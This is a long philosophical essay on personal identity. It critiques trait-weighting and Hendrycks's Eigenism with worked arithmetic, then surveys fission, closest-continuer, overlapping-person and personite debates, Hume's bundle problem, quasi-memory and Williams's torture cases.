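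The share fails as a measure of how much of A is left. A's share drops from 0.7 to 0.4 when someone makes a copy, perhaps in another building, even though nothing about A has changed. Before the copy, it was only 0.7 because B exists. The same thing can happen without any technology. If half of Anna's pattern consists of secrets that only she knows, and she publishes them in a memoir with a million readers, she loses nearly all her credit for that half.

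Hendrycks can reply that a share measures how much an individual's wellbeing should count, not whether that individual still exists. He says his theory is compatible with a range of views about the numerical identity of AIs. The weight A loses goes to the copy, and nobody dies. This is a good answer for a theory of concern, but it isn't available to a defender of the weighted bundle who wants to say how much of the old Anna is left.

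The theory of concern has trouble with copies too. As long as somebody carries each piece, the shares add up to 1, so V is an average. If A is being tortured and has a wellbeing of −100, while B's is 0, V is −70. Adding one tortured copy of A lowers V to −80, and adding 999 lowers it to about −99.9. No number of copies can push V below −100. A blog post, *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, objects that creating vast numbers of copies of a man in torment would then be barely bad, if bad at all. It adds that an exact copy of Earth elsewhere would make the destruction of ours no great loss, and that in an infinite universe with infinitely many copies of us, everyone's share might be zero.

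Someone could answer that exact duplicates of an experience add nothing to it, so a thousand identical torments are no worse than one. This is a controversial claim about experience and needs its own argument.

The averaging can even make A's death an improvement by A's own standard. Suppose A has a wellbeing of 10 and B has 25. V is then 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 25, or 14.5. If A dies, B becomes the only carrier of six pieces, so B's share doubles to 0.6 and V rises to 0.6 × 25, or 15. Yet B is no better off, and four pieces of A's pattern are permanently lost.

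Hendrycks regards the dilution as an advantage when he applies the theory to whole communities, because it lets Eigenism avoid Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, which is that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of very happy people. Suppose a billion people have a wellbeing of 10, and 40% of their community's pattern is generic, such as biology and language that anyone might share. A hundred trillion newcomers then arrive with a wellbeing of 1, carrying only the generic part. They receive nearly all the credit for that part, so V falls from 10 to about 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1, or 6.4. More newcomers would make hardly any further difference. The problem has practical importance for Hendrycks, who warns in *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for a universe full of blissful AIs.

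*Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* argues that the same arithmetic gives worse results in other cases. If everyone has a wellbeing of −10, adding a vast number of people at −9 raises V to about −9.6, so creating all that misery counts as an improvement. And if we raised the billion happy people from 10 to 11 while adding the newcomers at 1, V would fall to about 7, even though everyone who already existed would be better off and the newcomers would have lives worth living. These results seem at least as hard to accept as the Repugnant Conclusion.

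Hendrycks also suggests an optional refinement for irreplaceable carriers. He transforms each individual's wellbeing with a curve whose shape depends on how irreplaceable that individual is, from 0 for an AI assistant with a full backup to 1 or more for someone like a spouse. At 1 the curve is a logarithm, which falls without limit as wellbeing approaches 0, so no finite benefit to others could justify destroying the spouse. But a logarithm is undefined for negative wellbeing, so he then adds 1 to wellbeing before taking it. The curve now falls only to 0 as wellbeing approaches 0, and the absolute protection disappears. If the spouse and the assistant each have a wellbeing of 10, the spouse now contributes about 2.4 and the assistant 10, so with equal shares it would be worse to lose the assistant. The refinement may not be needed, though, since Hendrycks argues that an agent who plans ahead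 will already take special care of carriers it can't replace.

### Rare and common traits

If a trait's weight depended on how many people have it, the weight would at least be a matter of fact. Neither Anna nor her neighbours would have to decide how much her honesty matters, because that would depend on the number of honest people. Hendrycks argues that traits everyone shares can't distinguish one person from another, and that an agent who gave them full weight would be closely connected to everything.

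But rare traits are often trivial. Suppose that Anna's honesty contains 1,000 bits of information, a generous estimate, and that she shares it with a billion people. Divided among them, it contributes only a millionth of a bit to her share. A random four-digit code that only she knows contributes all of its roughly 13.3 bits, over ten million times as much. Yet the experiments on moral traits suggest that most people would consider her honesty far more important to her identity than the code.

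Hendrycks notes that ordinary information measures count random noise, so scrambling an AI with noise could seem to fill it with information. He suggests using *effective complexity*, which measures only the regularities in something. Anna's code would then count for almost nothing. This only partly solves the problem, because not all trivia is random. Anna might have a private system for arranging her spices, with rules and exceptions, that nobody else has ever used. Effective complexity would count that system, and her honesty would still be divided among a billion people.

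The traits that tell people apart may not be the ones that matter. A fingerprint identifies Anna better than her kindness does, but her kindness matters more. Weighting by rarity also makes the weight of her traits depend on what other people are like. If Anna were the only honest person in a corrupt town, her honesty would count for a great deal, but if her example made others honest, she would have to share that weight with them. Hendrycks would say that her pattern is now safer, since it can survive her death. That is a reason for her to teach, but it is strange that her own honesty counts for less the better she teaches.

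A defender of the weighted bundle could weight each piece by how rare it is at the start, keep those weights fixed and give every carrier full credit instead of dividing it. In the example with A and B, the six common pieces would each count half as much as the four rare ones, so A would score 1 and B would score 3/7, or about 0.43. An exact copy would also score 1 and leave the other two scores unchanged. This would work better as a measure of likeness, but the code and the spices would still outweigh honesty. And if she used these scores to weight wellbeing, each new copy would add as much as the original, so deleting 999 identical copies would no longer count as a small loss.

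### Caring about those who carry one's pattern

On Eigenism, a parent has reason to save her own child from a fire before two strangers, because the child carries far more of her. To estimate how much more, Hendrycks starts with things like conversations, household life and shared projects. He gives more weight to private experiences than to common ones, discounts them as they fade, and divides the credit. For an imagined typical person, these are some of the results:

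| Carrier | Share |
|---|---|
| Self | 0.577 |
| Spouse | 0.093 |
| Only child | 0.085 |
| Close AI companion, if sentient | 0.070 |
| Best friend | 0.020 |
| Family dog | 0.0038 |
| All 7.8 billion foreign strangers together | 0.0049 |

The dog's share is over three quarters as large as that of all the foreign strangers combined. *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* objects that one enjoyable meal would then matter more than feeding everyone in India. By these estimates, 1.4 billion Indians have a combined share of about 0.0009, so the meal would matter more if it did its eater even a six-hundredth as much good as the food did the average Indian. Hendrycks calls the numbers illustrative and admits that the hours and rates of fading are guesses. He also says that people have further reasons not to harm strangers, since everyone benefits from living where others condemn cruelty.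 Better guesses could change the numbers a lot, but strangers would still count for very little, because billions of others also carry almost every relevant trait that each stranger carries.

The blog post's deeper complaint is that Eigenism gives the wrong reason for helping people. The post argues that a husband should help his wife for her own sake, not because part of him is in her. If she had dementia and lost her memories of the marriage, she might count for little more under Eigenism than any other patient. (His share would rise, since he would be the only carrier of those memories.) The post also objects that Eigenism keeps the egoist's assumption that we should care only about ourselves, and changes only the account of what we are. If we discovered that each of us is an indivisible soul, the theory would seem to imply that we should be selfish.

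Hendrycks allows that the weights in his equation need not be a matter of identity. A parent could then give her child a large weight only because he is her child. That meets the objection, but the weight no longer follows from how much of her pattern he carries, and that link was supposed to explain why partiality is rational.

The post also claims that if a stranger's child happened to be more like you than your own, you should save the stranger's child. Whether this follows depends on how Eigenism measures sharing. Its definition uses mutual information, which measures dependence, such as that created by inheritance, including inheritance from a common source. A child who resembles you by pure chance has no mutual information with you, just as when two people toss separate coins and both get heads, knowing one result doesn't help predict the other. But the simplified formula counts whatever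 pieces two patterns have in common, wherever they came from, so by that formula the stranger's child might well come first.

A defender might prefer the stricter definition for this reason, but it counts dependence without likeness, which also has odd results. A son who adopts the opposite of every opinion his father holds has as much mutual information with him, on those questions, as a son who agrees about everything. A stalker who has learned all of Anna's secrets has a great deal of information about her, so Anna would have more reason to care about his wellbeing than about her colleagues'. Counting a trait only if it matches Anna's and came from hers, as the causal formula does, would exclude both cases, but it would also exclude a husband who has known her for forty years and picked up none of her traits.

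## Duplicates, division and overlapping persons

The causal formula gives Ben a score of 0, because Anna did not cause any of his traits. It gives a perfect score to any exact copy made from Anna, so two such copies would both get one. They cannot both be Anna, because then they would be the same person as each other. This is probably the most serious difficulty for any theory that bases identity on traits or memories.

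### Two claimants to be Guy Fawkes

The modern debate goes back to an argument Bernard Williams made in the 1950s, reprinted in his collection *Problems of the Self* (1973). Williams imagines a quiet, churchgoing man called Charles who wakes up one morning loud, blasphemous and bullying, and claims to remember a different past. Every claim that historians can check fits the life of Guy Fawkes, who tried to blow up the English Parliament in 1605. Other claims explain facts that had puzzled the historians. One might conclude that Fawkes has come back to life in Charles's body.

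But if this could happen to Charles, it could happen to his brother Robert at the same time. The argument then goes as follows:

1. If Charles's character and apparent memories are enough to make him Fawkes, Robert's are enough to make Robert Fawkes.
2. If both brothers are Fawkes, they are one man, who is in two places at once.
3. That is absurd, so they are not both Fawkes.
4. Nothing favours one brother over the other, so neither is Fawkes. Each has only become like him.
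5. Charles is related to Fawkes in the same way whether or not Robert changes too. So Charles isn't Fawkes even if he alone changes.

The last step is the easiest to resist, and Williams admits that it isn't a proof, since the number of candidates might make a difference. He supports it with the general principle that identity is one-one, meaning that a thing can be identical to only one thing. Any number of people could have apparent memories that fit Fawkes's life, so having such memories can't be what makes someone Fawkes.

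He also refuses to save such a theory by adding an arbitrary rule. His critic Coburn had imagined a man, George, who vanishes, and an exactly similar man who appears a moment later. We could make the relation one-one by requiring the new man to be the first to occupy the place George left. But suppose George vanished from his bed, and someone then moved the bed to another house. It would be unclear where the new man had to appear, or why the place should matter.

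Williams concluded that identity requires the same body. The lecture notes *Physical and psychological fission* (1999) point out that bodies could divide too, and Williams himself considers a man who splits like an amoeba. He answers that we establish that two bodies are the same by tracing the history of one to the other, and a complete trace would reveal the split, but comparing Charles's memories with Fawkes's life would never reveal Robert. The difference is real, but a defender of the weighted bundle can use it too. If a later trait counts only when it depends on an earlier one, she also has to trace histories, and a complete trace from Anna onwards would find every copy. She would still have to say which copy, if any, was Anna.

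### One person divides

Parfit's version of the argument meets the causal requirement. It uses *fission*, the division of one person into two later people, each mentally linked to the first. In a case Parfit takes from David Wiggins, surgeons divide a person's brain and put each half into a new body. Both people who wake up have the original person's character and apparent memories.

Suppose this happens to Anna at 20, and call the women who wake up Lena and Rita. Each has all of Anna's traits at Anna's levels, and has them because Anna did, so each scores 1 as a continuation of Anna. Lena scores 0 as a continuation of Rita, because neither woman got her traits from the other. If identity were a causal score of 1, Lena would be Anna and Anna would be Rita, but Lena would not be Rita.

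It is hard to say that Anna dies. Most people agree that she would survive if surgeons moved her whole brain to a new body, and people have survived with half of their brain destroyed. So she should also survive if surgeons moved only one half. Parfit asks, "How could a double success be a failure?" It is no easier to say that she is Lena but not Rita, because nothing distinguishes them.

We could say that Lena and Rita are one woman with two bodies and a divided mind, but they might live at opposite ends of the earth and fail to recognise each other if they met. Or we could say that they are two people who together make up a third, Anna. Parfit reports Michael Woods's objection that if Lena and Rita fought a duel, three people would seem to be fighting, one on each side and one on both.

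Four other answers have had more influence:

| Answer | Only Lena wakes up | Lena and Rita both wake up |
|---|---|---|
| Closest continuer | Lena is Anna | Neither is Anna, who no longer exists |
| Identity is not what matters | Lena is Anna | Neither is Anna, but for her this is about as good as surviving |
| Overlapping persons | There was one person all along | There were two people all along |
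| Capped degrees | Lena is Anna to degree 1 | Each is Anna to degree 0.5 |

### The closest continuer

Nozick (1981), in *Personal Identity through Time*, proposes that an earlier thing is identical to whichever later thing is its closest continuer. Closeness depends partly on causal connection and partly on likeness. According to *Trouble with Overall Similarity*, Nozick judges likeness by "some weighting of dimensions and features in a similarity metric". The causal formula for a weighted bundle is therefore almost a version of his theory. Nozick doesn't supply the weights, and calls his view a schema into which others can put such details.

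The weights can decide which of two candidates is the original. The Athenians are said to have preserved Theseus's ship by replacing its planks as they decayed. Suppose someone kept the old planks and built a second ship from them. Cooper (2008), in *Nozick, Parfit, and Platonic Glasses*, suggests that a ship's material and its functional structure arguably count equally, which creates a dilemma. If the repaired ship scores 1 for structure and 0 for material, and the rebuilt ship scores 0 for structure and 1 for material, they tie at 0.5. If structure had a weight of 0.51 instead, the repaired ship would be the original.

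In a tie, Nozick's theory picks neither candidate, so Anna ceases to exist when she divides. But if the operation reduces Rita's love of chess from 0.7 to 0.6, her score falls to 0.99, below Lena's, and Lena is Anna. Whether Lena is Anna can therefore depend on a small change in how much Rita loves chess.

Further trouble arises if the two wake at different times. Suppose Lena wakes on Monday and Rita wakes on Friday, in a hospital on another continent. If Lena is Anna until Friday and then isn't, somebody has ceased to exist although nothing has happened to her. If Lena was never Anna, an event on Friday helped to determine who woke up on Monday.

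Philosophers often object that whether *a* is *b* should depend only on *a* and *b*. Robert Williams (2011), in *Part-Intrinsicality*, says that survival seems to depend on what goes on with you, not in your environment, and that this is one reason why fission is so awkward. Hawley, in *Fission, Fusion and Intrinsic Facts*, agrees that closest-continuer theories seem deeply unsatisfactory, but thinks this objection identifies the feature people dislike without explaining what is wrong with it. The case of the two hospitals partly explains what is wrong, because nothing that reaches Lena's hospital could account for the change in who she is.

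Some philosophers accept this drawback. *Personal Persistence and Post-Mortem Survival* quotes Dean Zimmerman's advice that Christians who believe people are material things should "learn to live with" the closest continuer theory, since it would help explain how someone could live again after death.

### Survival without identity

Parfit's criterion of identity also requires that there be no second candidate, so he agrees with Nozick about who is Anna. He avoids the unpleasant consequences by denying that the answer matters. Anna's relation to Lena is just what it would have been without Rita. If that relation would have contained everything Anna cared about in surviving, it still does. Parfit compares someone who regards division as death to someone who regards a drug that doubles her lifespan as death, because division also provides extra years, though they run at the same time.

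Anna might still have reasons to dislike the prospect, because Lena and Rita would have to share one set of friends and one job. Parfit, in his reply to Lewis, allows that division might not be quite as good as ordinary survival. Someone could similarly hold that being married twice is not quite as good as being married once, but it would be absurd to say that marrying twice amounts to staying single.

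Anna could also make plans for both women, such as continuing her career as Lena and trying something new as Rita. But she couldn't settle a conflict between duty and desire this way. If she decided to do her duty as Lena and follow her desire as Rita, Lena would wake up with the same conflict.

This answer suits the weighted bundle because two people can both score highly against a third. It also covers the reverse case, where two people fuse into one. Parfit imagines that he likes the architect Palladio and intends to visit Venice, and fuses with someone who likes Giotto and intends to visit Padua. The resulting person has both tastes and both plans. If the two originals have conflicting traits, such as one always voting Labour and the other Conservative, the resulting person is a floating voter. Parfit says that only the very self-satisfied would think of such changes as death.

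If Anna at 20 fused with Ben and every trait settled halfway between their levels, the resulting person would differ from each by half the 0.065 that separates Anna from Ben, and would score about 0.97 against both. A threshold that this score passes can't be a test of identity, because the resulting person would be identical to both Anna and Ben, which would make Anna and Ben the same person.

### Two people all along

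Lewis treats division as he treats Methuselah's long life. On his account, Lena and Rita were two people from the start who shared every stage before the operation, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. Because of this overlap, we counted them as one person and called them Anna.

It is strange to say that there were two people on the operating table only because of what happened later. Parfit compares this to claiming that East and West Germany were different nations even before 1945. John Perry's answer is close to Lewis's, but the count depends on when we ask. *Other versions of multiple occupancy* (1999) explains that if we ask before the operation how many people are in Anna's room, the answer is one, but if we ask afterwards how many *were* in it, the answer is two.

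Lewis hoped to reconcile Parfit with the common-sense view that identity is what matters in survival. Parfit holds that what matters is the R-relation, the mental continuity and connectedness between stages. Lewis argued that we needn't choose between the two views, because two stages are R-related exactly when some one person includes both.

Suppose that Lena dies a week after the operation and Rita lives for another fifty years. Rita's old age is R-related to the stage that she and Lena share on the operating table. By Parfit's standard, Lena therefore has what matters in survival at that stage, but by the standard of common sense she doesn't, because she will be dead in a week. Rita includes both the stage on the table and the old age, but Parfit asks, "isn't this the wrong person?" Lewis had shown that every stage R-related to one of Lena's stages belongs to *someone* who shares that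 stage with her, but to keep both standards he needed every such R-related stage to belong to Lena.

In his postscript, Lewis grants that if Lena had wanted herself in particular to survive, her desire would not be satisfied. But he denies that she could have wanted this, because the shared stage does the thinking for both women. Each of its thoughts belongs to both, and one thought can't be a selfish wish for Lena's survival and also a selfish wish for Rita's. If they know about the operation, the closest they can come to an ordinary desire to survive is a wish about "us", either that at least one of them lives on (the weak form) or that both do (the strong form).

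Rita's long life satisfies the weak wish, which she and Lena share, so Lena gets what she wanted. It doesn't satisfy the strong wish. But Rita would have had the strong wish too, and she clearly gets what matters, so Lewis concludes that satisfying the strong wish can't be what matters.

If the operation comes as a surprise, both women think "let me survive", but "me" doesn't refer to either of them, so nothing could satisfy that wish. Lewis says they must also have had the weak wish unknowingly, and that the rest of us must have it too.

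We might object that a single thought can come true for one thinker and not for another. If two people each think "I will win", only one of them may be right. Lewis answers that the thinker here is the stage, and there is only one stage. This answer is consistent, but it brings him much closer to Parfit. Few people would say that, in wanting to go on living, they have always wanted at least one of the people now thinking their thoughts to go on living. And if Lena can have what matters although she will be dead in a week, common sense is wrong about what matters.

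### A cap on the total

Reading the score as a degree of survival creates another problem. If Lena and Rita are each Anna to degree 1, and both will be happy, division doubles what Anna can look forward to. With a thousand successors she would have a thousand times as much to look forward to, so it would be rational to divide as often as possible.

Braddon-Mitchell and Miller avoid this by requiring that the degrees never add up to more than 1. They argue that someone with $1,000 to distribute between two successors who are equally closely related to him will naturally give each $500, and that each should count as him to degree 0.5. They accept that the degree then depends on who else exists. This is unsurprising on their desire-first view, because people's concern for one successor might well change if there were another.

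The money is weak evidence, however. A mother with two children may leave each of them half of her estate because the money is limited, and it doesn't follow that she cares about each only half as much as she would about an only child.

The cap also affects people who haven't divided in any ordinary sense. Suppose someone switches on Freddie's recent backup by mistake while he is drinking coffee. Freddie an hour later would normally be Freddie to degree 1, and the backup is Freddie to degree 0.9. If we scale these degrees proportionally to add up to 1, Freddie survives his coffee break only to degree 0.53, although nothing has happened to him, and the backup gets the other 0.47. This resembles what copying did to the original's share under Eigenism.

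Anna would also have no selfish reason to mind if Lena died painlessly soon after the operation. Rita would then be the only successor and her degree would rise from 0.5 to 1, so the total would stay the same. In effect, the cap gives Anna the weak wish that Lewis describes, but it does not make Lena's death any less bad for Lena.

### A person inside a person

Lewis's answer to fission depends on his definition of a person, which requires that a person not be part of any larger sum of R-related stages. Gilmore argues in *Homunculi are people too!* that this requirement wrongly excludes some people.

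He imagines Allyson, an ordinary human being who lives for 95 years but is also a small part of a vast conscious being called Zebulon. Zebulon might be a nation whose citizens, including Allyson, act like the neurons in a brain and signal to one another by radio. Allyson is usually happy and thinks mainly about numbers and sports, while Zebulon is usually depressed and thinks mainly about literature. Neither remembers the other's experiences or controls the other's actions. Zebulon is a sum of R-related stages and Allyson is part of him, so by Lewis's definition she isn't a person.

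Lewis couldn't easily dismiss the example. He thought that mental states are whatever plays the right causal role, so a mind needn't be made of neurons. He also had very liberal views about what is possible, and accepted that people could appear out of thin air.

Gilmore's small repair is to ask whether a person's stages are *among* a larger collection of R-related stages, instead of whether the person is part of a larger sum. A brick can be part of a house without being one of the houses in the street. Similarly, Allyson's stages are made of some of the same matter as Zebulon's, but none of them is a stage of Zebulon. No larger collection of R-related stages includes hers, so she is a person, and so is he. Anna's stages from her twenties still don't make a person, because they are among the stages of her whole life. The new definition treats ordinary fission as the old one did.

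Lewis's claim that stages are R-related exactly when one person includes both also needs repair. Every stage of Allyson is part of Zebulon, so Zebulon includes both her stages and his own, although hers are not R-related to his. One option Gilmore suggests is to stop defining a person's stages as all the stages that are parts of that person.

### Too many people in one chair

The weighted bundle produces extra people in ordinary life, as well as in imagined cases such as Zebulon. Different weights make a different bundle. If we move 0.01 of weight from Anna's faith to her honesty, the total difference between Anna at 20 and at 60 falls from 0.31 to 0.303. With a threshold of 0.7 and an even rate of change, the original bundle lasts from age 20 to about 58.7, and the new one to about 59.6. When Anna sits down at 30, both bundles are in her chair, along with infinitely many others with slightly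 different weights. Even if the weights were settled, her five traits could make up 31 different bundles.

If each of these is a person, an enormous number of people are thinking Anna's thoughts. None of them can work out which one she is, since they all have the same evidence.

One reply is to count the bundles as one person. Many slightly different collections of rocks have an equal claim to be Kilimanjaro, but we still say there is one mountain because the collections are almost the same. Likewise, we can say that one woman is in the chair because the bundles share nearly everything, and "Anna" can refer to all of them without singling one out. This works as long as the differences don't affect anything we care about, but the bundles have different futures, and people do care about those.

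### The personite problem

Mark Johnston has turned these futures into a moral objection. A *personite* is a person-like thing that lasts for only part of a person's life, such as Anna from 20 to 30. Kaiserman, in *Stage Theory and the Personite Problem*, sets out Johnston's argument that personites matter morally. It calls two things duplicates if they are exactly alike in themselves, whatever surrounds them, and it has three premises:

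1. Every possible person matters morally.
2. If one of two duplicates matters morally, so does the other.
3. Every personite is a duplicate of some possible person.

It follows that every personite matters. To support the third premise, Johnston imagines a woman who springs fully formed from a swamp, for ten years is exactly like Anna from age 20 to 30, and then suddenly dies. She would surely matter, and she differs from Anna's personite only in what comes before and after those ten years.

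If personites matter, ordinary prudence seems cruel. Suppose Johnston spends months learning Hungarian for a trip to Hungary. *Johnston's Puzzle about Personites* discusses Shorty, one of his personites, who endures the studying but ceases to exist before the trip. Johnston seems to be making Shorty suffer for somebody else's benefit. Similarly, when he keeps a promise, he burdens personites that didn't exist when he made the promise.

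The weighted bundle makes this problem worse. *Ontological Dumpster Diving* points out that adjusting any parameter, such as the degree of connectedness required, produces many personites, and each weight in the bundle is another parameter. Suppose Anna saves for a pension that starts at 59. The bundle that ends when she is 58.7 pays in for decades and gets nothing, while the one that lasts until she is 59.6 collects for several months.

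Counting by near-identity helps with part of the problem. If Anna has a toothache, there is one toothache, however many bundles have it, so we needn't multiply her pain by the number of bundles. But counting this way doesn't answer the complaint that a bundle makes a sacrifice for a benefit it will never receive.

Another reply is that only maximal persons matter, meaning those that are not part of a longer life of the same kind. Robert Williams notes that being a person does seem to be maximal. But whether something matters would then depend on what happens afterwards. If Anna dies tonight, the sum of her stages up to now is a person and matters in its own right, but if she lives until tomorrow, it never mattered. We accept this for roads, since ten miles of tarmac are a whole road only if the tarmac stops there. It is harder to accept for something that can feel pain, and a defender of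 maximality has to reject Johnston's second premise.

I find it more promising to question the moral principles. *Johnston's Puzzle about Personites* observes that even if an oracle told us that personites exist, we would still think that Johnston may make Shorty learn Hungarian, but that his neighbour may not enrol Johnston in a class without Johnston's consent. Our rules about consent and compensation developed for people with separate bodies and lives, and they may not apply between a person and part of that person's life. *Johnston versus Johnston* (2022) likewise argues that a plausible ethics is possible even if personites matter as much as persons.

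Kaiserman instead denies that the extra bundles are persons. On the stage theory he defends, Anna is a single stage, and she will be old because one of her later counterparts is old. No long sum of stages, maximal or not, is a person, so a personite isn't a duplicate of any person and the third premise fails. Kaiserman thinks such sums are no more an object of concern than the sum of himself and Mick Jagger. The theory also describes fission neatly. One woman is on the operating table, and she will be Lena and will be Rita, because both are her counterparts.

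But the stage that sits through a Hungarian lesson doesn't last until the trip either. Kaiserman would say that the stage *will* be in Hungary, because it has a counterpart there. If that is enough to compensate a stage, it seems enough to compensate Shorty, whose stages have the same counterparts.

The stage theory also replaces many persons with many counterpart relations. Kaiserman accepts this and holds that a theory of personal identity has to find the one relation that determines what a person has reason to do. For a weighted bundle, each set of weights gives a different relation, so how much Anna should put into her pension may depend on whether her weights at 20 or at 60 are the right ones.

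## What makes the traits belong to one subject

A mixture of Anna's honesty and curiosity at 20 with Ben's sociability, faith and love of chess scores 0.96 against Anna at 20 under the original weights, which is higher than either Ben or the older Anna. But nobody has this character, because two of the traits belong to Anna and the other three belong to Ben, whom she has never met.

A list of traits doesn't explain what makes them one person's traits. On the weighted-bundle view, Anna is the bundle, so we can't explain what holds it together by saying that the traits are all hers. The causal requirement doesn't help either, because it determines which later honesty continues which earlier honesty, but not which honesty and which curiosity belong to the same person.

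### Hume's second thoughts

Hume ran into this problem with his bundle of perceptions. In the *Appendix* to his *Treatise* (1740), he reviews his reasons for denying that there is a separate self. He asks us to imagine a mind simpler than an oyster's, with only one perception, such as thirst. We find the thirst but no self that has it, and he argues that adding more perceptions could never give us the idea of a self. But he cannot explain what binds the perceptions together. He finds himself in a "labyrinth" and calls the difficulty "too hard for my understanding", though perhaps not insuperable.

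Hume blames two principles that he can neither reconcile nor give up: distinct perceptions are distinct existences, and the mind never perceives a real connection between distinct existences. Siakel writes in *Hume's Appendix Problem and Associative Connections* that virtually every interpreter agrees these principles are consistent. The trouble must therefore come from some further claim that Hume doesn't state.

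Cottrell (2015), in *Minds, Composition, and Hume's Skepticism in the Appendix*, sorts most interpretations into two groups. Some hold that Hume doubted his explanation of why each of us *believes* she is a single mind. Others hold that he doubted his account of what a mind is, and so of what actually unites its perceptions. (A few think that he had no problem with either.)

Those who think Hume was worried about what unites perceptions disagree about what went wrong. Fogelin (1992), in *Philosophical interpretations*, suggests Hume treated perceptions as substances, which cannot inhere in anything and do not need to, so nothing was left to hold them together. Loeb, in *Causation, Extrinsic Relations, and Hume's Second Thoughts about Personal Identity*, points to Hume's account of causation, on which one event causes another partly because similar events follow each other elsewhere. If causation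 unites a mind, then whether two perceptions belong to the same mind depends on things outside that mind, and Loeb suggests Hume found this intolerable. Pears, in *Hume's Recantation of His Theory of Personal Identity*, thinks Hume saw a gap in his theory but had only a vague idea of what would fill it.

Cottrell interprets Hume as holding that several perceptions form a whole only if the mind connects them, which requires a further perception in the same mind. The mind can connect some of its perceptions this way, but not all of them at once, because no further perception would be left to connect them.

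A defender of the weighted bundle can avoid most of these difficulties by rejecting Hume's view of causation. Experiments can show that one state of a system depends on another. But an argument like Cottrell's applies to anyone who lets an agent's own values set the weights. Those values are in the bundle too, so something else has to make them belong to the same subject as Anna's honesty and not Ben's.

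### Whether a trait needs an owner

In *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, the Cheshire Cat fades away until only its grin is left. This is absurd because a grin has to be some creature's grin. A grin or a dent depends by its very nature on something else, which Madden (2024) calls its *bearer* in *Personal Identity and the Self*. Madden asks whether experiences need bearers too.

On a no-bearer theory, the traits do not belong to a subject. If you close your eyes and attend to your sensations, you may find a faint hum, some orange light and a taste of coffee, but nothing that has them. If introspection reveals the whole nature of an experience, then experiences have no bearers. Madden suggests, by comparison with lightning, that the theory need not imply that a pain could exist all by itself. A flash of lightning needs charged particles and the right atmosphere, but it does not have to be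 the flash of any particular object. Similarly, a pain might need a working brain without being, by its nature, the pain of any particular brain or person.

The philosopher G. E. Moore had a good reply to this use of introspection. He distinguished what I see from my seeing of it. The hum and the taste of coffee are things that a subject is aware of, so we shouldn't expect to find the subject among them. If an experience is a relation between a subject and an object, it can't exist without a subject. The no-bearer theory does better if an experience is just an instance of a quality, such as a patch of felt blue. The theory is consistent, but it relies on a disputed account of perception.

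Even if Madden's claim is true, it doesn't help the weighted bundle much. Madden restricts it to conscious sensory experience, and allows that a tendency to show off at dinner parties or a gift for gymnastics is a disposition of a particular human being. Anna's shyness is partly a matter of what she would do if a stranger spoke to her, so there has to be a person who would respond. Replacing Hume's perceptions with traits lets the bundle theory explain how people survive dreamless sleep, but traits need an owner more obviously than perceptions do.

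A defender can reply that the owner of the traits is a living human being, not a soul. This is reasonable, but it gives up the claim that nothing beyond the bundle owns the traits. It also leaves little for the bundle to explain. If the human being is honest, shy and good at chess, and can think, it already seems to be Anna. Madden defends the view that we are animals of this kind. If Anna were a bundle distinct from the animal, either there would be two thinkers in her chair or Anna would not be a thinker.

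### Memory without an owner

Locke's critic Joseph Butler objected that memory presupposes personal identity. If Anna can remember only her own experiences, we can't explain what makes an experience hers by saying that she remembers it. Pomona College's *Circularity objection* (1999) points out that this would be a problem for someone who wants to build persons out of more basic things, because memories would be no more basic than persons. A defender of the weighted bundle wants to do this, so she has to describe memories without saying whose they are.

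Shoemaker (1970), in *Persons and Their Pasts*, says that a person *quasi-remembers* an event if their present knowledge of it corresponds to an awareness that *someone or other* had of it at the time, and came from that awareness in the right way. Remembering is the special case in which the earlier awareness was one's own.

Suppose surgeons copied Anna's memory of forgetting her lines in a school play into Ben's brain. He would quasi-remember standing on the stage, and might say "I forgot my lines". Normally, when we remember doing something, we can't be wrong about who did it. In Shoemaker's example, if I accurately remember shouting that Johnson should be impeached, I can't have mistaken someone else for myself, though I might mistake John's twin for John. But Ben could be wrong. Roache (2006) explains in *A defence of quasi-memory* that he could infer only that somebody forgot their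 lines. Whether it was him is a further question, which a theory of identity can answer by looking at his other links to the girl on the stage.

Some philosophers think this is not enough. *Further thoughts on memory* reports Marya Schechtman's view that some memories could pass between people, but not the autobiographical memories of experiences that matter to personal identity. It replies that she underestimates the empirical evidence for quasi-memory. According to *Memory, Quasi-Memory, and Pseudo-Quasi-Memory* (2009), John McDowell argues that even the newer theories are vulnerable to an objection like Butler's.

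Traits are harder to describe without presupposing personal identity. An honest person says what *she* believes. If we weaken honesty as Shoemaker weakened memory, someone is quasi-honest if they say what someone or other believes. A spokesman who accurately reports a minister's opinions would then be quasi-honest, even if he lies whenever he speaks for himself, and a general who is fearless about risking other people's lives would be quasi-brave.

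Shoemaker noticed a similar feature of mental states in general. As Madden explains, we usually define a mental state by its causes and effects, and these definitions seem to require that both belong to a single subject. A fear, for example, comes from what a person has seen and makes that same person run.

A defender could escape the circle by defining all the states together. A subject would be any system in which beliefs, wishes and fears affect one another and jointly control one body's speech and actions. Honesty would be whatever in that system makes its speech match its beliefs. This definition doesn't name an owner, but it relies on how the states are organised, which a list of levels and weights leaves out.

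### Torture tomorrow

In *The Self and the Future*, Bernard Williams (1970) tells one story that supports psychological theories of personal identity and another that counts against them. In the first, two people, A and B, enter a machine that copies the information from each brain into the other. Beforehand, they learn that one of the people who come out will get $100,000 and the other will be tortured, and each has to choose on selfish grounds who gets what.

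Suppose A asks for the money to go to the person in B's body, but the experimenter tortures that person instead. The victim, who has A's memories, will complain that he chose the opposite to avoid this. It looks as if A chose wisely, was unlucky, and is now in B's body. deRosset (2025) sets out the underlying argument that the person in B's body is A, because it is rational for A to hope that this person gets the money, and that hope would be rational only if this person were A.

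In the second story, someone who has you in his power tells you that he will torture you tomorrow. He then adds one detail at a time:

1. You will have forgotten this announcement.
2. You will have forgotten everything else you now remember.
3. You will seem to remember a different past.
4. That past will be the real past of someone now living, copied from that person's brain.

Williams thinks none of these additions should lessen your fear. People can lose their memories, or go mad and think they are George IV, and still be in pain. He suggests that the fear rests on the principle that you could feel pain tomorrow in any psychological state except one, such as unconsciousness, that itself prevents pain.

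Yet the second story is just one side of the first. The first story implies that A should be glad if the person in his old body is tortured, while the second implies that he should be terrified. Ninan (2021), in *Williams on the Self and the Future*, describes Williams as claiming that such a case supports bodily continuity when we imagine it from the first-person point of view, and psychological continuity when we imagine it from the third-person.

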